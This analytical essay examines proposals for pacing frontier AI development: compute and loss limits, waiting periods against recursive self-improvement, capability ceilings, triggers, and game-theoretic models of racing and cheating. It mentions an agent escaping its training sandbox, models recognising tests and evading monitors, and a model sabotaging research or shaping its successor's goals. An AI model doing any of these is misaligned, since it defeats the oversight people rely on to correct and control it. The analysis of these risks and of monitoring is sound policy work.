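A fixed cap on research's share of compute also loosens as total compute grows. A developer that lowers the share from 64% to 15% cuts its research compute by a factor of 4.3. If its total compute then grows 2.2-fold a year, its research compute returns to its starting level after about 22 months. The developer is still far behind where it would have been without the cap, but its research is no longer slower than today's. To hold research compute constant, the agreement would have to lower the share from 15% to 6.8% after one year and 3.1% after two. Developers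 could instead agree to cap the absolute amount of research compute.

Either way, the developers would have to agree on how much each company gets. A 15% limit would allow a company with 10 million chips to use five times as many for research as a company with 2 million, so a common percentage preserves the leader's advantage. It is also hardest on a company with few customers, which has no profitable use for the chips it can't use for research. Allowing every company the same number of research chips would favor the smaller companies, and the largest would probably object.

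Under Larsen and Dean's rule, a safety project that also makes models more capable uses up the research allowance, so a developer might drop it in favor of ordinary training. To avoid this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest in *How to pace the US frontier* that developers use at least 70% of their computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety work, leaving at most 5% for secret research. Developers would publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share. A company gains little by advancing capabilities in public, so auditors would not have to judge what each project was for.

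Amodei considered a cap on research compute in September. By November he preferred to block models that reach a capability threshold without safety and security to match, because this rewards developers for making models safer, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*. Parekh adds that a compute cap would directly hurt demand for chips. That objection is weaker against a cap on the share of compute used for research, because a company could still buy as many chips as it likes and use them to serve customers.

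Amodei's argument about incentives is better. A research cap stays the same even if a developer makes its models safe. But his alternative requires someone to measure capability reliably, which a compute cap does not.

### Pretraining loss as a shared measure

OpenAI's chief scientist put forward a measure of capability on November 22. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by how well they predict text they have not seen. Models learn this in pretraining. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". After "I really like", the evaluator looks up the probability that the model gave to "chocolate". The evaluator does the same for every token (a word or piece of a word), takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability, and averages the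 results:

log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Researchers also call this number the pretraining loss, and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A lower score is better. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 37% would score 0.99, and one that gave each 50% would score 0.69.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki, the chief scientist, wants developers to agree on common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross these limits until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. Pachocki did not say where the first limit should be. Stanciuc gives GPT-3.5's score as about 0.99 and reports that OpenAI's newest models score below 0.8. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know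 which.

This measure registers improvements that a compute cap misses. If a developer finds a method that gets the same prediction from a third of the compute, its training compute falls but its loss doesn't. The score is also available before the later stages of training begin, so a developer could stop there. As a research tool, loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, according to Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. (Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer, and this was his reply to Pachocki.)

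OpenAI's data also give some idea of how far progress has departed from growth in compute. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analyzed the data for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The data cover 13 models scored on the same text from OpenAI's codebase. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Going from 0.8 to 0.7 would take four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one.

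Growth in compute is very unlikely to explain this alone. Suppose fivefold yearly growth had produced the old decline, and every fivefold increase lowered the score by the same amount. Compute would then have to grow about 90,000-fold a year (5 to the power of 7.1) to produce the new decline. Under standard scaling laws, the required growth would be even larger, because each further fivefold increase in compute lowers the loss by less than the one before.

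However, the old decline may be a poor baseline. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the model behind the jump as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining, applied a backlog of ordinary human research and then used computing power it already had. The sevenfold figure would then exaggerate the change, and part of the fall would come from compute after all. Raschka would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis, which would help show whether compute contributed to the fall.

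The philosopher Toby Ord raised another doubt, that the shape of the curve might be an artifact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) calls this unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the test set is small. Anthropic's curve, which Kaplan published with his reply, ends with a steep fall for an unreleased November model. Along with McCandlish's disclosure about training compute, this suggests that better methods matter a great deal at more than one company. Setting a schedule by extrapolating either the slow or the fast trend would be rash.

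### How developers could get around a limit on loss

Pretraining is only part of training. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and the training process rewards success. This can greatly improve a model without changing its pretraining loss. Kaplan's reply compares loss with Anthropic's internal index of overall capability, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures:

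| Model | Pretraining loss (approximate) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet likewise had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's pretraining scores changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so a loss limit could have allowed most of that period's progress.

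In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that if a limit had held loss fixed, about 52% of the progress in the best open-weight models would have continued, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, and fitted a line that predicts a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, from its loss and release date. Scores rose by 6.9 points a year among models with the same loss, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models.

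Ivanov concludes that a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, if his result carries over to the leading companies. It may well not, because developers in his sample were free to improve pretraining, and if a cap prevented that, they would put more effort into reinforcement learning. His results do weaken the criticism that newer models look better in OpenAI's data because developers train them on more code. He got about the same answer with web text as with code.

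Kaplan also worries about that shift of effort because he thinks reinforcement learning carries a greater risk of misalignment than pretraining. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and flawed ones seem to have contributed to some recent incidents. A limit on loss could therefore slow AI down while making it more dangerous at each level of capability. His argument is strong, though Anthropic has a stake in the matter because the limit would apply to it.

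Comparing companies is harder than comparing one company's models, but this problem looks fixable. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 104. A model that splits the passage into 130 tokens has a loss of 0.80 per token. One that splits it into 160 has a loss of 0.65 and appears to have broken a limit that sets a minimum loss of 0.7. An evaluator can correct for this by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens. Both companies also measure loss on their own private code, so outsiders can compare only the slopes for now. An independent body could assemble a shared test set.

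Deliberate cheating is a bigger problem. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a highly capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives zero probability to any token containing Z, so its perplexity is infinite and it complies with any limit. Auditors would catch this trick, but a developer might find subtler ones, or might change its training objective for legitimate reasons and end up with higher perplexity. Perplexity also depends on how confident a model is. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) analyzes this mathematically and shows that the model with the lowest perplexity isn't always the most accurate.

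The same three AI Futures researchers worry most about overhang, meaning progress that developers have made but not yet used. A developer under a loss limit would keep finding better pretraining methods and could use them all to catch up quickly when the limit ended. Someone who stole those methods could catch up even sooner. Research caps also create an overhang, because a company can switch its chips back to research overnight, but it would not have made the discoveries in the meantime.

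They still favor the proposal as it stands, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because a flawed standard could lead to a better one. That seems right if loss is one of several measurements. Kaplan also wants developers to track overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### A speed limit on AI building its successor

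Amodei's November essay addresses this last concern by calling for "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement", separately from pacing the frontier in general. Anthropic's 14-day wait is a shorter version of the 60 to 90 days he wants the law to require.

A waiting period limits how quickly one generation of AI can follow another when each helps build the next. Its effect is small today but would grow as AI got faster at building its successors. The table shows how many generations a year are possible if work on each model starts only after the previous model's waiting period ends.

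| Time to build a new model | No wait | 14 days | 90 days | 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 3.8 | 1.3 |

A 90-day wait allows at most about four generations a year, however fast the AI works, while a 14-day wait allows up to 26. Anthropic's version would therefore prevent only the most extreme runaway progress, which fits Lifland's low estimate of its effect.

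The nine-month column is a proposal from Lifland and colleagues to let developers use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The length is their best guess. Besides slowing progress, a long wait would delay the point when a model could sabotage research or shape its successor's goals to suit its own, and would give evaluators time to examine the model before it could do either.

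The table overstates the effect because human researchers and older models keep working during the wait. The developer loses only the extra help that the newest model would have given. A developer could also respond to the rule by building fewer generations with a bigger jump between them, or by updating one model continuously and never declaring it new. The rule therefore needs to define a new model, perhaps as any version that scores more than a set amount above the last one to complete its wait. That definition would again require a measure of capability.

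The rule should also cover other companies' models. If Anthropic releases a model on the day it finishes training, a rival could use it for AI research during the 14 days when Anthropic may not. An agreement would have to start the 14-day period for every member at the same time.

Anthropic's other step, postponing its next model's pretraining from November to January, is a single delay rather than a speed limit of this kind, because nothing restricts the pace after the delay ends. Amodei said its main purpose was to give the company time to improve security and alignment (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

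### A ceiling on how far AI may exceed people

A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Altman and Brockman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. The limits would rise as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

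A capability ceiling most directly addresses what many people fear. A research cap or a waiting period only affects when a dangerous model arrives, but a ceiling could keep it from arriving until someone knows how to control it. Meanwhile, companies could keep improving models for medicine or science that are far below the ceiling.

Altman and Brockman don't say how high the ceiling should be. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they suggest perplexity as a measure and say the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. They name no one to check compliance and set no penalty for breaking the limit. They leave it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. The education writer Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses their essay as a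 fancy way of saying there are no limits.

The ceiling has other difficulties besides the missing number. A log-perplexity of 0.7 doesn't correspond to any multiple of human ability, and AI exceeds people by very different margins in different fields. A model could be far better than any mathematician and still worse than an ordinary manager at running a project for a year. A model could also stay below a ceiling on average skill while being dangerously good at hacking. Separate ceilings for cyberattacks, biology, AI research and the evasion of monitoring would be less elegant, but evaluators could test models against them.

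### What starts a limit, what lifts it and who decides

A limit can start on a fixed date, as Larsen and Dean's would in January 2027, or when a specified condition is met. People who doubt that AI research will speed up dramatically have little reason to accept a date, but they might accept a condition they expect never to be met. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, proposes a conditional design that could appeal to them for this reason. Its report recommends that policymakers first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. If a developer crosses a threshold, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff from those activities into either spreading existing AI more widely or making further automation safer.

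IFP's version of pacing is mild. It could allow AI to improve much faster than it does now, as long as jumps in hacking ability like Claude Mythos's didn't happen every day. The report also leaves the hardest part, setting the thresholds, to others.

Anthropic's June essay on recursive self-improvement offers one possible trigger, a system that can design and develop its own successor with full autonomy. This trigger would be clear enough but very late, because by the time anyone confirmed it, a developer would already have the system that the limit is supposed to delay. A trigger set at partial automation would give more warning. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, proposes tracking how much of the company's research AI leads, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power.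 It estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

An agreement might, for example, lengthen the waiting period from 14 days to 90 when AI leads half of the work at any member company. If AI's share kept rising at its recent rate, it would reach half within about six months. But Anthropic's figure of 26% comes from its own models' ratings, and a company close to the trigger would be tempted to overstate its human staff's contribution. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) argues that AI's share of development work and people's ability to monitor it deserve at least as much attention as model performance.

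Another possible trigger is a sudden acceleration in capabilities, but experts disagree on whether one has occurred. IFP notes that Anthropic's benchmarks showed a new, faster trend with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speedup as of August. The answer can depend on the test. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found that progress on several metrics had accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived, but it found no such acceleration on WeirdML, in which models get only five attempts to submit working code.

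It can also depend on whether one looks at the industry or at single companies. The blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024, that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, perhaps because both companies adopted large-scale reinforcement learning. If so, a trigger based on each company's own trend would have fired twice for the same change in method.

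Incidents are easier to recognize. Constantin reports that in September OpenAI paused work on its strongest models for a time after an agent got out of its training sandbox. Companies have already shown they can carry out such a pause, but a rule requiring one would punish honesty, because a developer that looks hard for escapes will find more of them and have to pause more often.

Lifting a limit may be harder than starting one. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning that a model writes out as it works. He expects current auditing methods to get worse as models improve, and models to get better at recognizing tests. Evidence that it is safe to continue would then become less reliable as the need for it grew. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, goes further, arguing that nobody knows how to get strong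 evidence that resuming is safe and that nobody is likely to find out soon.

If he is right, a limit that depends on such evidence will either become a lasting ban or, more likely, lead companies to lower the standard until they can meet it. They could guard against lowering the standard by writing down the test in advance. A hypothetical test might require monitors to catch 99 of 100 planted acts of sabotage in trials that an outside group designs, so that it would be clear if a company failed.

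Lifland and colleagues would eventually replace fixed milestones with a limit on risk, as estimated by outside assessors. Their example is an existential risk of less than 1% a month. At that limit, the risk over a year would be about 11% (1 − 0.99¹²), which is alarmingly high. A risk limit does at least make explicit how much danger a regulator is accepting, which a limit on loss or compute doesn't. But nobody can measure existential risk the way they measure compute, and two honest assessors' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten. Lifland and colleagues accept that this approach is more vulnerable to government incompetence or malice than their simpler options.

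Who makes the judgment matters more when a limit depends heavily on judgment. Pachocki's proposal relies on developers to commit themselves, and Larsen and his colleagues would add a third party to settle disputes. Amodei wants a qualified agency that could block a training run inside a company. IFP would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation write guidelines for managing rapid growth in capabilities, and would fund it to advise officials and companies.

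Whoever decides will have to do so quickly. During a six-month review, effective compute nearly quadruples at the 15-fold yearly growth in the worked example, and increases sevenfold at 50-fold growth. It would be safer if, by default, the limit took effect as soon as a measurement crossed the threshold and the developer argued its case while the limit was in force.

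## Why rival developers might agree to slow down, and why they might cheat

Even a limit that everyone can measure will fail if companies do better by breaking it. Frontier developers have several reasons to want the whole industry to slow down, but also at least one strong reason to pull ahead once the others have slowed. Whether they keep to the limit depends on how dangerous they think racing is and how soon their rivals would catch them cheating.

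### What a company gains when everyone slows down

The most immediate gain from slowing down together is money. OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple its 2025 spending, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Some of that spending buys only a few months' lead. Suppose a new model costs $10 billion to develop and earns $2 billion a month, after running costs, until a better model replaces it. A company that has to replace its model every six months earns $24 billion a year, spends $20 billion on two new models and keeps $4 billion. If every developer replaces its model only once a year, the company spends $10 billion and keeps $14 billion. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would also buy time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

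The saving would be smaller in practice, because developers have already committed to pay for a lot of computing power. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites a press estimate that Anthropic signed compute agreements worth up to $517 billion in the eleven months to August 2026, many of them lasting years. Anthropic would still owe that money if it did less research, so it would have to earn it from customers. Customers do want the computing power, at least for now. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan in September to protect capacity for existing ones.

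Slowing down also reduces the chance of accidents and the lawsuits that follow them. A company has reason to care about its rivals' accidents too, because lawmakers are likely to respond with rules for everyone. When the chief executives endorsed pacing in September, members of Congress were begging the House speaker to keep the chamber in session to act on AI. Berkowitz suggests that publicly putting safety ahead of growth may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown with terms set by others.

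A cartel, meaning a group of competitors that agree to limit competition, would want several of the same things:

| What a company gains | Would a cartel gain it too? | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| Lower spending on new models | Yes | Whether the freed chips serve customers or stand idle |
| Longer earnings from each model | Yes | Whether prices for existing models keep falling |
| Fewer accidents and lawsuits | Partly | Whether serious incidents become rarer |
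| Time for safety work | No | How much compute and staff go to safety, and what they publish |
| Less risk of harsher law | Yes | Whether the companies support binding rules or resist them |

Outsiders can't observe an executive's motives, and an executive may want a slowdown for both safety and profit. Prices and output are better evidence, because a cartel makes money by keeping prices high. If developers slowed their research and used the chips to serve more people at falling prices, they would not be acting like an ordinary cartel, though their customers would still wait longer for better models. Accepting inspectors is weaker evidence of good intentions, because a cartel has trouble catching members who cheat and might welcome the help.

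### Temptation or mistrust

Game theorists describe the choice with four payoffs. A company gets T (for temptation) if it races while its rival complies, R (reward) if both comply, P (punishment) if both race, and S (sucker) if it complies while its rival races. The left half of this table uses T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The right half uses the same commercial payoffs but adds a 50% chance that racing by either company causes a disaster that leaves both with nothing.

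| The company's choice | No disaster risk: rival complies | No disaster risk: rival races | 50% risk: rival complies | 50% risk: rival races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comply | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Race | 5 | 1 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The left half is a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, so both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each if both had held back. AI companies have a strong temptation to race. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, as demand surged for AI that writes code and carries out tasks. A company that held back during that kind of growth could lose a lot of business.

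The right half is an assurance game. A company that trusts its rival to comply does best by complying too, which gives it 3 instead of 2.5. If it expects the rival to race, it does better by racing, which gives it 0.5 instead of 0. With these payoffs, the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game when the risk of disaster passes 40%. At that risk, the payoff of 5 for racing while the rival complies has an expected value of 3, the same as when both comply. Above it, the companies need to convince each other that they will comply, which is easier than removing a temptation to cheat.

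In *Racing to Ruin*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) conclude that when risk is low compared with the profit from better models, a firm keeps developing regardless of what its rival does. When risk is high, it wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. The paper opens with an exchange at Davos in January 2026, where an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach.

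People in either game would give these answers, because in both games everyone prefers a payoff of 3 to what they get when all race. It would be more revealing to know whether Hassabis or Amodei would pause if the others already had and could not check whether he did.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, work out how dangerous racing has to be. Two firms choose how fast to improve their models while safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed. When the better model gets ahead of safety, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end their profits for good. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows when it races, β the rate at which its rival's racing shrinks that profit, and g the speed of safety progress as a fraction of full racing speed. If the risk is constant whenever models are ahead of safety, the outcome depends on how the yearly disaster rate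 compares with two cutoffs:

lower cutoff = (1 − g)(α − β)

upper cutoff = (1 − g)α

Suppose a year of racing doubles a firm's profit (α = 0.69), a year of its rival's racing cuts that profit by 40% (β = 0.51), and safety advances at half speed (g = 0.5). The cutoffs are then 0.09 and 0.35, or about a 9% and a 29% chance of disaster a year. Below 9%, permanent pacing is unstable because either firm gains by breaking away. Between 9% and 29%, both racing and pacing are stable, and the firms can get stuck in the worse one. Above 29%, pacing is stable but constant full-speed racing by both firms is not, because a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

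Two executives who differ only in their estimates of the risk could therefore reasonably disagree about whether to sign an agreement. The disaster in the model could be extinction or a serious accident followed by a permanent ban, since either would end both firms' profits. But the model includes only the firms' own losses. Anyone who also counts the harm to everybody else should want to slow down at a much lower risk, so an agreement that suits the developers may still let them go faster than the public would choose.

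### How repetition can support an agreement

Developers compete every month, so a company that cheats today can expect its rivals to retaliate later. In the simplest form of this threat, called a grim trigger, all developers comply until they detect cheating, and then they all race forever.

Let d be the discount factor, the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. A company that always complies gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − d) in total. If its rivals take k periods to notice cheating, a cheat gets T for k periods and P from then on. The first part is worth T(1 − dᵏ)/(1 − d) and the second is worth dᵏP/(1 − d). Complying is at least as good when

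R ≥ T(1 − dᵏ) + dᵏP,

which rearranges to

dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. If rivals notice cheating after one period, d must be at least 0.5. If they take four periods, d must be at least 0.84, because 0.84⁴ is about 0.5.

Ordinary impatience does little to undermine an agreement. Suppose each period is a quarter of a year and companies discount the future by 3% a quarter, so d is 0.97. Complying is then the better choice even if rivals would take five and a half years to notice cheating. But d also includes the chance that the game continues. If there is a 15% chance each quarter that outside events end it, perhaps because governments take over the developers, d falls to 0.97 × 0.85 = 0.82. Rivals would then have to notice cheating within nine months for complying to remain the better choice. Retaliation is therefore a weaker deterrent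 for executives who think AI will transform everything within a few years than for those who expect to compete for decades.

The economist George Stigler treated detecting cheating as the central problem of cartels in *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964). Members who have agreed on a high price can gain by secretly offering customers a lower one, and the others often have to infer this from the customers they lose. He thought sealed bids opened in public, as governments use, were ideal for a cartel because everyone could see which members had undercut the others.

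AI developers would get much less evidence of cheating than members of a price-fixing cartel do. A company that secretly cuts its prices takes sales from its rivals fairly soon, but a company with a secret research program takes no customers from anyone until it releases a better model. However, there are few AI developers, which makes them easier to monitor, other things equal.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives a formula for how long the delay can be. Suppose the firms in the example above also discount future profits at 25% a year and learn about each other's models only at release. With a 10% yearly risk of disaster, the agreement holds if the delay is at most about four months. With a 15% risk, the limit is about 21 months. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators for safety, but there is also a commercial argument for them, since Fudenberg and Koh suggest they could shorten the delay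 by revealing progress on unreleased models.

Faster detection can also undermine an agreement. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm would like to stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped. When firms only moderately trust each other to be rational, somewhat faster detection reduces the disadvantage of waiting and can destroy an agreement in which both would have stopped at once. Detection that is fast enough restores the agreement. With very little trust, every outcome in the model is a race that ends in disaster.

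The grim trigger, in which one violation ends cooperation for good, is also a poor way to punish cheating on an AI slowdown. It makes everyone less safe, including companies that complied, and one false accusation could end the agreement. A fine or a temporary loss of chips would hurt only the company that cheated, but someone would need the power to impose it.

### When one lead can end the game

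The calculation so far assumes that rivals can still punish a cheat once they catch it. Recursive self-improvement could make that false. If a few months of secret progress produced a model that was much better at building its successor, the cheat might be too far ahead for anyone to catch up.

Suppose there is a probability w that the cheat's lead has become permanent by the time its rivals notice. It then keeps getting T instead of falling to P, and the condition becomes

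dᵏ(1 − w) ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The same payoffs give these minimum values of d:

| Periods before detection | No chance of a permanent lead | 20% chance | 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

At 50%, complying is worthwhile only for a company that cares about the distant future as much as the present, and above 50% it isn't worthwhile even for that company. The rows also understate the harm of slow detection, because w should rise with k. A company that cheats for twelve periods has more time to build a permanent lead than one that cheats for one.

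*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), which examines agreements between countries, adds that the danger grows during a pause. Compute keeps accumulating while everyone complies, so a secret project needs less time to get past the capability level at which the others stopped. Suppose compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. Secret work that would take 12 months if it began at the start of a pause would then take about seven months if it began a year later. By then, inspectors who could have caught the project in time at the start of the pause might be too slow.

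These calculations may exaggerate the temptation to cheat, because they treat the permanent lead as a prize. A secret, rushed attempt at self-improving AI is the kind of project most likely to go wrong. A company that thought it would probably lose control of the result would give that outcome a value near zero, which brings back the assurance game. The worst case is a company that believes only its own project is safe.

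Altman described such a lead to OpenAI's employees in October, as The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* first reported. 龙, in *Altman提出AI发展的三条“终局之路*, gives a fuller account of the three outcomes:

- *An international agency* enforces safety standards, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear energy. Altman prefers this one.
- *The "Demis plan"*, after an old idea of Hassabis's, in effect merges the main developers or pools their results in an institution like CERN, the European physics laboratory, which then supplies new models to the participating countries.
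- *The "Eliezer plan"*, which Altman named after the AI safety theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, has one company achieve recursive self-improvement, use the resulting wealth to take computing power away from everyone else, and "melt" their chips.

In the payoff table, an agency would lower T by catching and punishing cheats. A merger would remove most of the reason to cheat, because the members would share the winnings. In the third outcome, one company would receive T permanently. Altman called this outcome "terrible" and said he included it for completeness, according to The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* (2026). Some employees took it as a veiled criticism of Anthropic, 龙 reports. Altman also told them that OpenAI couldn't give ground to its competitors for now. Someone who feared a rival's permanent win would say much the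 same whether or not he wanted an agreement.

### Models of a race with one winner

If one company's lead can decide the outcome, AI companies are in a race with one winner. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, presents the best-known model of such a race. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins, and it avoids disaster with a probability equal to its level of safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses the same model to study a promise to share extraordinary profits.

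Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and the loser gets nothing from a safe win by its rival. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could choose just under 0.3 and win. The leader can stay in front only by lowering its own safety to 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Now suppose the winner shares enough that losing safely is worth 60% as much as winning. The leader can then choose a safety level of 0.5 without giving its rival a reason to overtake it. In general, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the fraction of the prize that the loser misses, up to a maximum of 1.

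Close races are therefore the most dangerous in this model, and a pact to share profits makes them safer. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams can behave more dangerously when they know more about each other's capabilities, whereas openness helps in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. The main difference is that Armstrong's teams choose once and can't respond to what they learn. Openness is more likely to help companies that can still slow down or retaliate, which is a reason to establish openness before anyone is close to winning.

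In later models, teams choose repeatedly whether to take precautions. In *To regulate or not* (2019), careful teams pay more and move more slowly, but careless ones risk losing everything they have gained. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that people find out a team is careless and refuse to buy its products. Teams divide the market in proportion to their speed, so a team that triples its speed by skipping precautions gets 75% of the market against one careful rival, instead of 50%. Leaving aside the cost of precautions and the prize for finishing first, a one-in-three chance of exposure cancels this gain, because two-thirds of 75% is 50%. If the prize is large, the chance of exposure must be much higher to cancel the gain.

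*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to quantify the present race. In its model, each of three developers chooses what share of its compute to spend on capabilities research during the takeoff, the period in which AI goes from automating software engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. The takeoff lasts 18 months if they race and 69 months if a common rule sets one share for all of them to maximize their combined payoff. Under the rule, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 6%.

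Gan measures the pressure to race by how much danger a month's delay must remove before a company will accept it. For the industry as a whole, the delay must remove 0.25 percentage points of cumulative hazard, which only makes up for delayed profits. For one racing company, it must remove 8.3 points. Ignoring the two-thirds of the danger that falls on its rivals adds 0.5 points to the company's threshold, and wanting to win customers from them adds 7.5. In this model, a one-year head start raises a company's chance of winning the commercial prize from a third to 55%.

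These figures show how the incentives interact, but they are poor estimates of the incentives' strength. Gan assumes that racing developers spend 50% of their compute on research, then calculates how much the prize must matter to make them do it. The 75% chance of catastrophe comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project. If the chance is 25%, the figure of 8.3 falls to 1.7. The common rule would cut research to 0.06% of compute, which no developer has come close to proposing.

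Comparing acting alone with acting together is more useful because it concerns how rivals respond. If one of the three developers adopts the common rule's research share alone, the other two slow down only from 50% to 35%. Risk falls to 57%, and this reduction is a little over a quarter of what the rule achieves when it binds all three. A voluntary pledge by all three would not last, since each would gain by speeding up again.

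Developers race harder when there are more of them. In Gan's main case, two developers devote 11% of their compute to research, three devote 50%, and four devote 95%, the most the model allows. This result assumes that the industry's total danger stays the same as developers are added. If each new developer adds to the danger, each may race less hard, though the total risk still rises.

### Leaders and laggards want different agreements

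A leading developer would probably prefer a limit on how fast effective compute grows, while a laggard would prefer a ceiling on the total, and each can describe its preference as the safest option. Suppose one developer's effective compute is 10 and another's is 5. If both may grow threefold a year, they reach 30 and 15 after a year, and the leader still has twice as much. If they agree on a ceiling of 20, the leader stops there and the laggard catches up.

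In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, pacing is stable only if the leader gives up its lead. The leader stops, either immediately or after racing a little further, and waits while the follower develops at full speed to catch up. Waiting is worthwhile for the leader if the follower will then pace alongside it, but the leader loses by waiting if the follower will always race. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the loss is only about 1.5% of the value of the leader's future profits, but that is enough for a profit-maximizing firm to keep racing. If safety has fallen far enough behind, the leader never waits. An agreement is therefore easier to reach before safety has fallen that far behind.

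Developers that are behind may be more tempted to cut corners on safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to what their opponent had done in the previous round. Playing a game is very different from running an AI company, but the result agrees with Armstrong's model, in which the threat from the team behind makes the leader cut its safety.

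The companies' public positions fit this pattern only loosely. Meta has been behind the leaders, and 龙 reports that Zuckerberg opposes the kind of regulation Anthropic wants because he thinks it would burden newer developers. SpaceXAI was also behind, but Musk endorsed Amodei's essay. His company agreed in 2026 to rent Anthropic one of its two main data centers and part of the other for up to $15 billion a year. A trailing developer with that much income from the leader has less to lose from an agreement that keeps the leader ahead, provided the agreement doesn't reduce the leader's need for chips.

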